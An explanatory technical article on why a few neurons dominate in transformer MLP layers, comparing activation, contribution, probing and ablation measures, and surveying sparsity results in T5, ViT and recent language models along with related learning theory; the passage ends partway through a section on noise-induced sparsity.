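# Why a few neurons dominate in densely connected neural networks, and what they reveal about a network's outputs

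## Neurons, dense connections and four ways to measure dominance

In a densely connected neural network, every neuron receives all of its layer's input and contributes to all of its layer's output, so any neuron can affect the result. But on a given input, a small fraction of the neurons often accounts for most of the activity or most of the effect on the output. Researchers have found dominant neurons in language models and image classifiers, and some have proposed that single neurons store a fact, track the sentiment of a text or cause false answers. Whether a dominant neuron explains an output depends partly on what "dominant" means. At least four measures are in use, and they can rank the same neurons differently.

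Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers, or MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers, work on each position separately. They hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Below, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP layer.

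### An MLP layer as a sum over neurons

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write the layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, and $k_i$ is a vector of weights belonging to neuron $i$, which training has fixed. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ multiplies each coordinate of the input by the matching weight and adds up the results. The activation function $\sigma$ then turns this sum into the neuron's activation, a single number. Finally the neuron adds a multiple of its second fixed vector, $v_i$, to the layer's output, and the activation sets the multiple. (Many models also add constants, known as biases, which the formula leaves out.)

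Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, because the key detects a pattern in the text and the value makes certain next words more likely. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, they found a neuron in the first layer that responded most strongly to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer that responded to text about television shows.

"Dense" means that each $k_i$ has a weight for every input coordinate and each $v_i$ has one for every output coordinate. T5-Base, a Google language model, has 768 coordinates per position and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, so each MLP layer has about 4.7 million weights.

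The activation function determines when a neuron's activation is zero, in which case the neuron adds nothing to the output. The simplest common choice is ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Smoother functions such as GELU and Swish (also known as SiLU, $z$ times the logistic function of $z$) behave much like ReLU for large inputs but return small negative values for negative inputs near zero. Exact zeros are therefore rare, and counting "active" neurons requires choosing a threshold.

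Many recent models use SwiGLU, one of several gated layers that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared. Each neuron now has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its activation is a product:

$$a_i = \text{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

One factor acts as a gate on the other. The layer needs three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair, and SwiGLU still predicted missing text better than ReLU did. He had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers. A SwiGLU activation can be large and negative, which matters for any ranking of neurons. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction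 in gated models had negative activations, so a search for the highest activations would miss them.

### The residual stream and RMSNorm

An MLP layer adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The stream at a token position starts as the vector for that token, and each attention and MLP layer takes the current sum as input and adds its own result. A neuron's output therefore stays available to all later layers unless a later component deletes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

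The coordinates of the stream are its channels. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage a meaningful feature to line up with a single neuron during training. No such function acts on individual channels, so one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads or writes it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore say that neurons, unlike channels, form a privileged basis. A single MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels.

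Before a layer reads the stream, most current models rescale it. Llama, Mistral and Qwen do so with RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the method, which divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

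Doubling every channel leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, so the next layer's output depends on the proportions within the stream, not its overall size. One huge channel therefore shrinks all the others. With gains of 1, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) as it is, but turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). A single value can thus change the input to every neuron in the next layer.

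### Why dense wiring does not spread activity evenly

The weights are fixed, but the sums $k_i \cdot x$ change with the input. For example, two ReLU neurons with input weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are densely connected, since each receives both coordinates of the input. On the input (3, 1), the first neuron has activation 2 and the second has activation 0. On (1, 3), these values are reversed. The two neurons therefore have the same average activation over these inputs, even though only one is active on each input.

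In a large layer with random weights, before any training, neurons' weighted sums are positive and negative about equally often, so ReLU sets the output of roughly half the neurons to zero on any input. In many models, training then lowers the active share much further, to a few per cent in some. Activation sparsity means that many neurons are inactive on a given input, though every neuron may still be active on some input.

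How much a neuron's activity or silence reveals about a network depends on how the network encodes things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two schemes. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit, so a unit for chimpanzees would stand only for chimpanzees. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. If a network with distributed patterns learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes carry over to gorillas because the two patterns overlap. A local scheme needs some extra process to generalise in the same way. The paper treats the two schemes as compatible, since different modules could handle different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than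 it has neurons by letting features share neurons, is a modern relative of the distributed scheme.

Trained transformers show signs of both local and distributed representation. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key that Geva and colleagues sampled, which suggests the local kind. But when the researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of next words, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it on at least 68% of the texts they tried. This conversion is crude for early layers, which may not yet encode anything in terms of next words.

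### Activation, contribution, prediction and cause

The easiest measure is the activation $a_i$, since software can record it while the network runs, but it ignores $v_i$. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten makes its activation ten times as large without changing the function the layer computes. It therefore makes sense to compare one neuron's activation across inputs, but a comparison between two neurons depends partly on a scale that has no effect on the network's output.

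Contribution corrects for this by measuring the size of what the neuron writes, $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$, relative to the size of the layer's whole output. But contributions have directions and can cancel. Oskin measured them only along the direction that raises the score of the token the model goes on to predict. In a typical case among 18 models, the contributions against that token totalled seven times the net contribution in its favour. A single prediction rested on between 3,000 and 200,000 components (neurons and their counterparts in attention layers) when contributions were measured against the total of their absolute sizes, but on dozens when they were measured against the net. The choice of denominator can therefore change the number of neurons that seem to matter by orders of magnitude. A test on one model gives Oskin's smaller count some support. Eight components were enough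 to reproduce the model's prediction with all others at that position set to zero, whereas eight random components never were in 115 attempts.

A third way to rank neurons is by how well their activations predict a property, such as whether a text is in French or whether an answer is false. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the property from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A neuron with $v_i = 0$ could predict perfectly whether a text is in French and have no effect on any output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the same distinction between finding associations with a concept and investigating how later computation uses an intermediate result.

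Measuring a neuron's causal effect requires changing its activation. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average and records how the output changes. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value, or adds to it, to shift the output. A separate run for each of hundreds of thousands of neurons takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead use attribution, a score that estimates the effect, usually from gradients. A gradient describes the result of a very small change, and Li and Janson warn that it can misjudge a component's overall importance in a strongly nonlinear network.

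### The choice of replacement value

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some set of inputs. The two can give very different results because the network has never run without the neuron, so no single replacement value represents its absence.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. The replacement deletes what the activation conveyed about the particular input, and it may also insert false information ("spoofing"), so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the neuron was doing. Replacing an activation with zero risks spoofing because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component. Mean ablation, which substitutes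 the activation's average over a chosen set of inputs, usually keeps the network closer to its normal state. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes it as deleting the information that varies across those inputs and preserving what is constant. Its result therefore depends on which inputs are chosen.

Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For each attention head and each MLP layer, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. At the median, this harm was 11.1% of the harm from zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation. No constant carries any information about the input, so the extra harm from zero and mean ablation must come from spoofing, which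 therefore accounts for most of the importance that zero ablation seemed to measure.

These were whole heads and layers, and the gap between mean and zero ablation can be much smaller for single units. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the units inside the attention layers of Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% when they replaced activations with their means and to 48.0% when they used zeros. Most of those units have activations centred on zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. The choice matters for the minority whose activations are centred elsewhere. The mean is not always the more natural value, because a ReLU neuron that switches between 0 and 1 never outputs its own average.

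### A layer with four neurons

A small example brings the measures apart. Suppose that a ReLU layer has four neurons and a single output number, and that on one input in ten the text is French. On French text neuron A has activation 10 and neuron B has activation 1; on other text both are silent. Neuron C has activation 8 on every input. Neuron D is always silent. For a French text the figures are:

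| Neuron | Activation | Average activation | Output weight | Contribution | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1.8 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A has the largest activation but supplies only about 1% of the output of 10.1. C contributes the most, at 79%. When each neuron's effect is measured relative to its average, B ranks first and C scores zero. A probe ranks A and B equally, because either one can be used to identify French text without error.

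Suppose a later layer labels a text "French" whenever the output exceeds 9. On other text the output is 8, so the label is always right. Zero ablation of C lowers the output on a French text to 2.1 and flips the label, so a researcher might conclude that C detects French. Mean ablation of C changes nothing, while mean ablation of B lowers the output to 8.3 and flips the label. Zero ablation shows that the network needs C's constant 8 to get near the threshold, and mean ablation shows that B distinguishes French text from English.

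Steering can mislead too, because it shows only that a neuron can change the output, not that it normally does. On an English text, setting B to 1 raises the output to 10 and produces the answer "French". Setting C to 10 has the same effect, even though C never varies in normal use and plays no part in telling languages apart.

Mean ablation can change the output even when the neuron is inactive. If D were inactive on French text but had an average activation of 0.5 over all inputs and an output weight of −4, mean ablation would raise its activation from 0 to 0.5 and lower the output by 2, more than the same operation on B would.

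Most disputes over dominant neurons in real networks are of this kind, with one group finding a neuron like A or C and mistaking it for one like B. These disputes are harder to settle in a real network because thousands of neurons act at once and later layers respond to every change.

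## Silent neurons in T5 and vision transformers

The simplest way to look for dominant neurons is to count how many neurons are active. Li and colleagues at Google Research did this for transformers with ReLU layers, where a silent neuron has an activation of exactly zero.

The main test case was T5-Base, a model with 24 MLP layers, which was trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Nothing in the training objective rewarded inactive neurons, but the share of neurons active on a given token fell from about 50% at the start of training to an average of 2.7% across all layers by the end, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The sparsest layer had 1.1% active (about 34 neurons) and the densest 12.0% (about 369). Most of the fall came early in training, and the share then stayed fairly stable.

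Li and colleagues found the same pattern in ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as T5 processes tokens. ViT normally uses GELU, so they replaced it with ReLU to make inactive neurons output exactly zero. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images, only from 47.78% to 47.58%. In the trained ViT, 6.3% of neurons were active on average. In T5, the share of active neurons was almost the same on new data as on the training data. In both models, the first and last few layers had a larger share of active neurons than the layers between them.

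The share of active neurons varied more in other architectures. In BERT, an older language model, it was under 10% in every layer. It was above 10% in every layer of two ResNets (convolutional image classifiers), and above 50% in one type of layer in MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention. Each layer of that type had only 384 neurons, which Li and colleagues suggest may be too few for sparsity to appear.

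### Different inputs, different neurons

An average of 2.7% of neurons active per token could arise in two ways. The same 83 neurons might be active on every token and the rest on none, in which case one could delete the rest. Or every neuron might be active on some tokens, with a different small set active on each token.

Li and colleagues ran a trained T5-Base on 409,600 tokens and recorded how often each neuron in the first layer was active. A few were active about half the time, but about 93.5% were active on fewer than 10% of the tokens. None was dead, since even the least active neuron responded to about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly four of them. The other layers looked similar.

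Different inputs therefore activate different neurons, so activity is concentrated in a few neurons for each input but not across the data as a whole. Li and colleagues recorded only which activations were above zero, so their count does not show how much each active neuron contributed.

Larger models were sparser in percentage terms. Among versions of T5 that differed only in depth, many middle layers of the 32-layer version had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower versions fell that low. Among versions that differed only in the number of neurons per layer, wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher number of them, so whether a wide model is more concentrated than a narrow one depends on whether one measures the percentage or the number.

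### Labels, natural images and spare capacity

Li and colleagues considered three possible causes and tried to remove each one, using ViT and ImageNet-21k.

The researchers first tested whether the labels caused the sparsity. A label such as "dog" groups many images together, so a network might need only a few neurons for each group. If this were the cause, meaningless labels should make the activations dense. The researchers replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels with random ones and trained a new model each time. Replacing 50% or 70% made the activations sparser. Replacing all of them made the earlier layers sparser still and the later ones denser, but every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.

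The structure of natural images could also have explained the sparsity. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related, so a compact description exists even if the labels are useless, and sparse activations might be that description. Training on images of random pixels, which lack this structure, made the first four layers sparser and the last few denser, and every layer again stayed below 10%.

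The remaining possible explanation was spare capacity. Large networks can memorise their training data, even random data, and might need only a few neurons per example to do it. To rule out memorisation, the researchers generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same pair twice. This had the largest effect, raising the share of active neurons in the middle layers to close to 10–20%, although the first four layers were again sparser than in normal training.

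None of the three factors explains the whole effect, because the active share stayed far below the 50% seen before training in every experiment. The endless-data experiment is the most informative because it removed meaningful labels, natural images and the chance to memorise all at once, yet most of the fall from 50% still occurred. Its active share was 10–20% in some layers, compared with a few per cent in a normally trained model, and the data seem to explain part of that difference.

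A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues complicates this. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 32 to 131,072 neurons on the MNIST images of handwritten digits and on random substitutes for them. On endless random data, the share of active neurons fell almost to zero. On a fixed set of random images, which a wide enough network can memorise, the share rose with width until the network could just fit the data, then fell. The share may have fallen on endless data because there was nothing to learn. If an image carries no information about its label, the best output is the same for every image, and a neuron whose activation varies with the image only adds error.

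### A gradient argument for the start of training

Li and colleagues ruled out the data as a full explanation. They then proved that the first training steps tend to lower the activations of active neurons, whatever the data.

Take a network that ends in a ReLU layer followed by a linear output layer. Neuron $j$ has weighted sum $p_j$ and output vector $v_j$, so the network's output is $f = \sum_j \sigma(p_j)\,v_j$. With a target $y$, the squared loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f - y\rVert^2$. For an active neuron $i$, the gradient of this loss with respect to its weighted sum is

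$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \langle f - y,\, v_i\rangle = \sum_j \sigma(p_j)\langle v_i, v_j\rangle - \langle v_i, y\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. Before training, the output vectors are random. They average to zero, and they have no correlation with one another or with the target. On average, therefore, every term with $j \neq i$ vanishes, and so does the last term. Only the neuron's product with itself survives:

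$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right] = p_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 > 0$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient means that the first steps lower $p_i$.

An example with one neuron and one output number shows why. Suppose the target is 3, the loss is half the squared error, and the neuron's output weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the neuron's activation is 2, the output is 2 or −2, and the loss is 0.5 or 12.5, which averages 6.5. Lowering the activation to 1 gives losses of 2 and 8, averaging 5. At zero the loss is 4.5 either way. A neuron with a random output weight is as likely to move the output away from the target as towards it, and a move away raises the squared loss by more than an equal move towards the target lowers it.

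ReLU makes the push one-sided, because once a neuron's sum on some input is negative, its gradient on that input is zero and the input gives no push back up. Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, under the slightly stronger assumption that all the output weights are independent.

Their measurements on BERT agree with this account. The neurons' weighted sums centred on zero before training and quickly shifted below it once training began. The same shift appeared when the researchers replaced ReLU with GELU or sigmoid, but not with tanh, and the tanh network was neither sparse nor as accurate. The gradient argument would predict this difference between sigmoid and tanh. Sigmoid outputs are always positive, so the average gradient always pushes the sum down. Because tanh is negative for negative sums, the average gradient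 instead pushes sums towards zero from both sides.

The proof covers only the start of training. After the first steps, the output weights depend on the target, so the last term no longer averages to zero. In the one-neuron example, if training has settled on an output weight of +1 and the activation is 2, the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so the next step raises the activation. Yet in T5-Base, the share of active neurons kept falling for some time after the proof no longer applied.

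The theorem also applies only to neurons directly before the output, whereas most of T5's MLP layers are deep inside the network and add to a residual stream. It gives the direction of the push but not its size, so it does not explain why T5-Base ended at 2.7% rather than 20%. Proposed explanations for why neurons stay silent through the rest of training include noise in the training steps, a preference for flat minima (solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights) and superposition.

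### Training with only 128 active neurons

Removing neurons that are silent on an input doesn't change the network's output, so a harder test is to silence some of the active ones too. Li and colleagues did this with their Top-$k$ transformer, in which each MLP layer keeps its $k$ largest activations after the ReLU and sets the others to zero, both during and after training.

For ViT they set $k$ to 128 out of 3,072 neurons. In a standard ViT trained on ImageNet-1k, a smaller image collection with 1,000 classes, an average of 5.67% of neurons were active, or about 174, so the limit removed some neurons that would otherwise have contributed. Its effects were as follows:

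| Test on ImageNet-1k | Standard ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy with 40% of training labels randomised | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy with 80% of training labels randomised | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise on the test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 8.42% | 7.48% |

The Top-128 ViT had almost the same accuracy as the standard ViT on ordinary data and performed better when many labels were wrong. With 80% of the labels randomised, the standard ViT began to memorise wrong labels after about 45,000 training steps, and its accuracy kept rising on the training set but fell on new images. The Top-128 version kept improving until the end of training. A version of T5 with 2.8 billion parameters lost only about 0.3% in accuracy under an even tighter limit, with 128 of 16,384 neurons active.

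The silent neurons were therefore unnecessary on any given input, as were the weakest active ones. However, the Top-128 model had its whole training run to adapt to the limit, so the result does not show that cutting a finished ViT to 128 neurons per layer would be harmless. The 128 neurons can also differ for each patch of each image, so the result does not identify any neuron that the network could lose altogether.

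Making activations too sparse can reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues added a penalty on the total size of the activations. A mild penalty reduced the active share to 4.52% and left accuracy at 74.98%. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced the share to 1.60%, about 49 neurons per layer, and accuracy dropped to 73.21%.

### Inactive neurons in current language models

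Unlike T5-Base and the ReLU version of ViT, most recent language models use SwiGLU or similar gated layers, where exact zeros are rare. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) recorded neuron outputs in Llama-3-8B and in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and found almost no zeros, so nearly 100% of their neurons are active on every token by the T5 definition.

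Some recent models still produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) measures them in Nemotron-H-8B, for example. Changing a model's activation function can also bring them back. *Stochastic activations* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, loosely based on Llama 3, that was switched from Swish to ReLU during fine-tuning. About 80% of its activations were then zero, but the model no longer performed competitively. Choosing the activation function at random during training restored its performance while keeping a high share of zeros. Together with the negative shift in the GELU version of BERT, these results suggest that smooth activation functions partly hide the tendency towards silence. But the roughly 20% of activations that were not zero is still a much larger share than T5's 2.7%.

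In a gated layer, each neuron's activation is the product of two factors, the gate and a second factor. Researchers have to choose a threshold and decide whether to apply it to the product or to one of the factors. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) uses the product, so a layer that keeps $k$ of its $n$ neurons and sets the other products to zero has a sparsity of $1 - k/n$. However, computing the products requires multiplying the input by two of the layer's three weight matrices, which limits how much computation this approach can save. Some methods therefore rank neurons by the gate alone, while COUNTDOWN, another method that *Prox* (2026) reviews, ranks them by the second factor alone.

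These rankings can differ from a ranking by the product. For example, a neuron with a gate of 0.01 and a second factor of 50 has an activation of 0.5, while one with a gate of 2 and a second factor of 0.1 has an activation of 0.2. The first neuron has the larger activation but looks inactive when ranked by the gate.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) defines sparsity by how many activations can be silenced without much loss of accuracy. For each token, the method keeps a layer's largest activations by absolute size until they make up a chosen fraction $p$ of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, the absolute sizes of the activations 6, −3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 10, so with $p = 0.9$ the method keeps the first two and silences the other three, giving a sparsity of 60%. The researchers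 lower $p$ step by step and measure the model's accuracy on nine tests of language and knowledge. The model's "critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

The table gives some of their results for models without instruction tuning. The last column, calculated from the others, is the approximate number of neurons per layer that remain when the rule uses the product.

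| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, by product | Critical sparsity, by gate | Neurons remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 22.8% | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 26.5% | 4,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 28.0% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 17.2% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 40.2% | 9,500 |

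Llama 3.1 8B thus needs roughly half of its neurons on a typical token, while T5-Base used 2.7%. The two figures measure different things, because T5's silent neurons contributed exactly nothing, while the neurons silenced in Llama contributed a little and the test allowed some loss of accuracy. Even with this allowance, Llama's activity is far less concentrated, so applying the 3% figure to current models would be a mistake.

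The effect of size is more consistent. In each family, the largest model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest model does, but a larger number of them, which matches what Li and colleagues saw when they widened T5. The trend has exceptions, such as Qwen2.5 3B, which tolerated more silencing (71.2%) than the 32B model. Critical sparsity also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that generates text by refining a whole passage in steps, it ranged from 50.8% on a test of pronoun resolution to 83.3% on a test of physical common sense.

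Some large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the neurons inside individual experts were about as sparse as those in ordinary models, so a small share of the neurons in the selected experts produces most of their output.

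Critical sparsity is a causal measure because it involves setting many neurons to zero at once, but those neurons are chosen only by their activations, not by how much they contribute to the output. A better ranking might therefore silence more neurons for the same loss of accuracy, and Szatkowski and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. Extreme activations can also distort the selection, because one enormous value raises the total so much that all the others look negligible. A model that keeps 99% of its average accuracy may still change its answers to individual questions.

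Song and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution instead. They multiplied each neuron's output by the gradient of the model's output with respect to it, then added a correction because silencing neurons in one layer changes the scores of neurons in later layers. With this ranking, they could silence up to 70% of the neurons with an accuracy loss below 5% on tasks such as question answering and summarisation.

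When Song and colleagues ranked neurons by output size, they found that Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost much of their accuracy on the common-sense test PIQA even with fewer than 20% of neurons silenced. The older OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, lost less than 5% with more than 60% silenced. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the 51.9% that Szatkowski and colleagues report for its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B. The selection rule probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Szatkowski's group also tried keeping a fixed number of neurons per layer and got very similar results on small models. Part of the gap may arise because Song's method also covers attention layers, while Szatkowski's does not.

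### Learning theory for networks with few active neurons

Work in learning theory shows that a layer of $s$ neurons, of which only $k$ are active on any given input, is more complex than a layer of $k$ neurons but simpler than a layer in which all $s$ can be active together.

Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations*, studied networks with one hidden layer,

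$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{s} u_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x - b_j)$$

in which at most $k$ of the $s$ neurons are active on any input that can occur. The number $b_j$ is a threshold that the dot product must exceed before neuron $j$ becomes active.

One of their examples is a lookup table. The input has two address bits and four data bits, and the network must return the data bit stored at the given address. Four neurons are enough, one for each address. Each has a threshold high enough that it can be active only when its address appears, and it then passes on the data bit. At most one neuron is active on any input, yet removing any of the four would produce errors at its address. With ten address bits, the same design needs 1,024 neurons, of which at most one (less than 0.1%) is active at a time. A network can therefore be much sparser than T5 even when it needs every neuron.

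Whether sparsity makes a network easier to learn from examples depends on the inputs. Awasthi and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of $n$ bits. If some strings can be far more common than others, learning can be very hard even when only one neuron is active at a time. This is because such networks can compute parity (whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd), a standard hard problem for many learning algorithms.

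Sparsity makes a network much easier to learn when all input strings are equally likely, because flipping one input bit seldom changes which neurons are active. The neurons' probabilities of being active add up to at most $k$, and from this Awasthi and colleagues derive that a random flip changes the active set with probability at most about $k\sqrt{\log(s/k)}/\sqrt{n}$. As long as the active set stays the same, the network is a linear function with limited slope, so a small change in the input changes the output little on average. A low-degree polynomial can approximate such a function, and ordinary regression can find the polynomial. The time this takes grows much more slowly than the exponential time that a broad class of algorithms needs for networks without the sparsity restriction.

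Sparsity can also reduce the number of examples needed for learning. Awasthi and colleagues showed that, for any distribution of inputs, roughly $ksn/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while networks without the sparsity restriction need at least on the order of $s^2/\varepsilon^2$. The first number is smaller only if $s$ is much larger than $kn$. In T5-Base, $k$ is about 83 and $n$ is 768, so $kn$ is about 64,000, while $s$ is only 3,072. The comparison is loose because T5's inputs are not bit strings, but it suggests that this guarantee offers no advantage for layers of that size.

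Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, a different group from the one that studied T5, found a sharper bound. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match purely random labels on $m$ examples. The lower it is, the more reliably good results on training data carry over to new data. For networks with at most $k$ active neurons per input, they proved that

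$$\text{complexity} \le C\,W R\,\min\!\left\{k,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{sk}{m}}\,\log^{3/2}(2m)\right\} + \frac{kB}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $W$ and $B$ limit the sizes of the weights and thresholds, $R$ limits the size of the inputs and $C$ is a constant. They also proved that, for some input distributions, no bound can be better than this except in the logarithms.

With enough examples, the main term grows with $\sqrt{sk}$, the square root of the total number of neurons times the number active at once. For T5-Base, $\sqrt{3{,}072 \times 83}$ is about 505. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a layer with 83 active neurons that change from input to input is about as complex as one with 505 neurons that can all be active together. The added flexibility comes from different inputs activating different neurons, which a count of active neurons on one input does not show.

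The thresholds matter too. Li, Sha and colleagues showed that if all thresholds are zero, and no input in a ball around the origin activates more than $k$ neurons, then at most $2k$ neurons in the network ever activate. Without a threshold, a neuron that has a negative sum on the input $x$ has a positive one on $-x$, so every neuron that can activate does so on one of these two inputs, and each input activates at most $k$. Large thresholds remove this restriction. Yang et al. (2024), in *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, had earlier derived a bound that depends on sparsity for networks with large thresholds.

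The formula that Li and colleagues give for T5's MLP layers has no thresholds, so if 83 of a layer's 3,072 neurons are active on some input, reversing the sign of every coordinate of that input would activate nearly all of the other 2,989. T5's layers are sparse only because the inputs they receive in normal use occupy a limited part of the input space.

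## Three other explanations of silent neurons: noise, flat minima and rare features

The gradient argument covers only the start of training. Later, training may favour silent neurons because they block noise, or because they make the output less sensitive to small changes in the weights. A neuron may also be silent on most inputs because it detects something rare.

### Noise in the input

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to remove random Gaussian noise added to 50,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The loss was the squared difference between the network's output and the original photograph, with no penalty on the neurons' activity.

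Noise changes which solutions have a low loss. Take one output number. Let $r$ be the target minus the output the network would give without noise, let $\eta_j$ be the change that noise causes in neuron $j$'s activation, and let $v_j$ be the neuron's output weight. The loss, averaged over the noise, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r - \sum_j v_j\eta_j\big)^2\Big] = r^2 - 2r\sum_j v_j\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j] + \sum_j v_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j^2] + \sum_{j\neq k} v_j v_k\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j\eta_k]$$

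The terms after $r^2$ come only from the noise. Bricken and colleagues describe the effect as three implicit loss terms that reward sparsity, a wide activation margin and specialised weights.

Sparsity and margin both follow from how ReLU treats noise. Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum would be $z$ without noise, and that the noise in this sum has standard deviation $s$. The errors in its activation are then:

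| Sum without noise | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $z = -2s$ | $0.008s$ | $0.006s^2$ |
| $z = 0$ | $0.40s$ | $0.50s^2$ |
| $z = 2s$ | $0.008s$ | $0.96s^2$ |

A neuron passes on nearly all of its noise when its input is well above zero and almost none when its input is well below zero. The squared error therefore falls when neurons are off, which favors sparsity.

The average error is largest when the sum is zero, because ReLU cuts off the downward half of the noise and keeps the upward half. The error is therefore smaller if the sum is far below zero on most inputs and far above it on the few where the neuron is useful. Larger input weights would not widen this gap relative to the noise, since they amplify both equally.

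The last term of the formula favours specialised weights. Two neurons with similar input weights receive similar noise, so their errors reinforce each other. If each has an output weight of 1 and an error variance of $s^2$, the combined variance is $4s^2$ for identical errors and $2s^2$ for independent ones. Neurons that detect different patterns avoid this extra variance, partly because they are seldom active together.

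Earlier analyses used an approximation for very weak noise, which gives a single penalty on the output's sensitivity to the input. Training with that penalty alone did not produce sparse activity.

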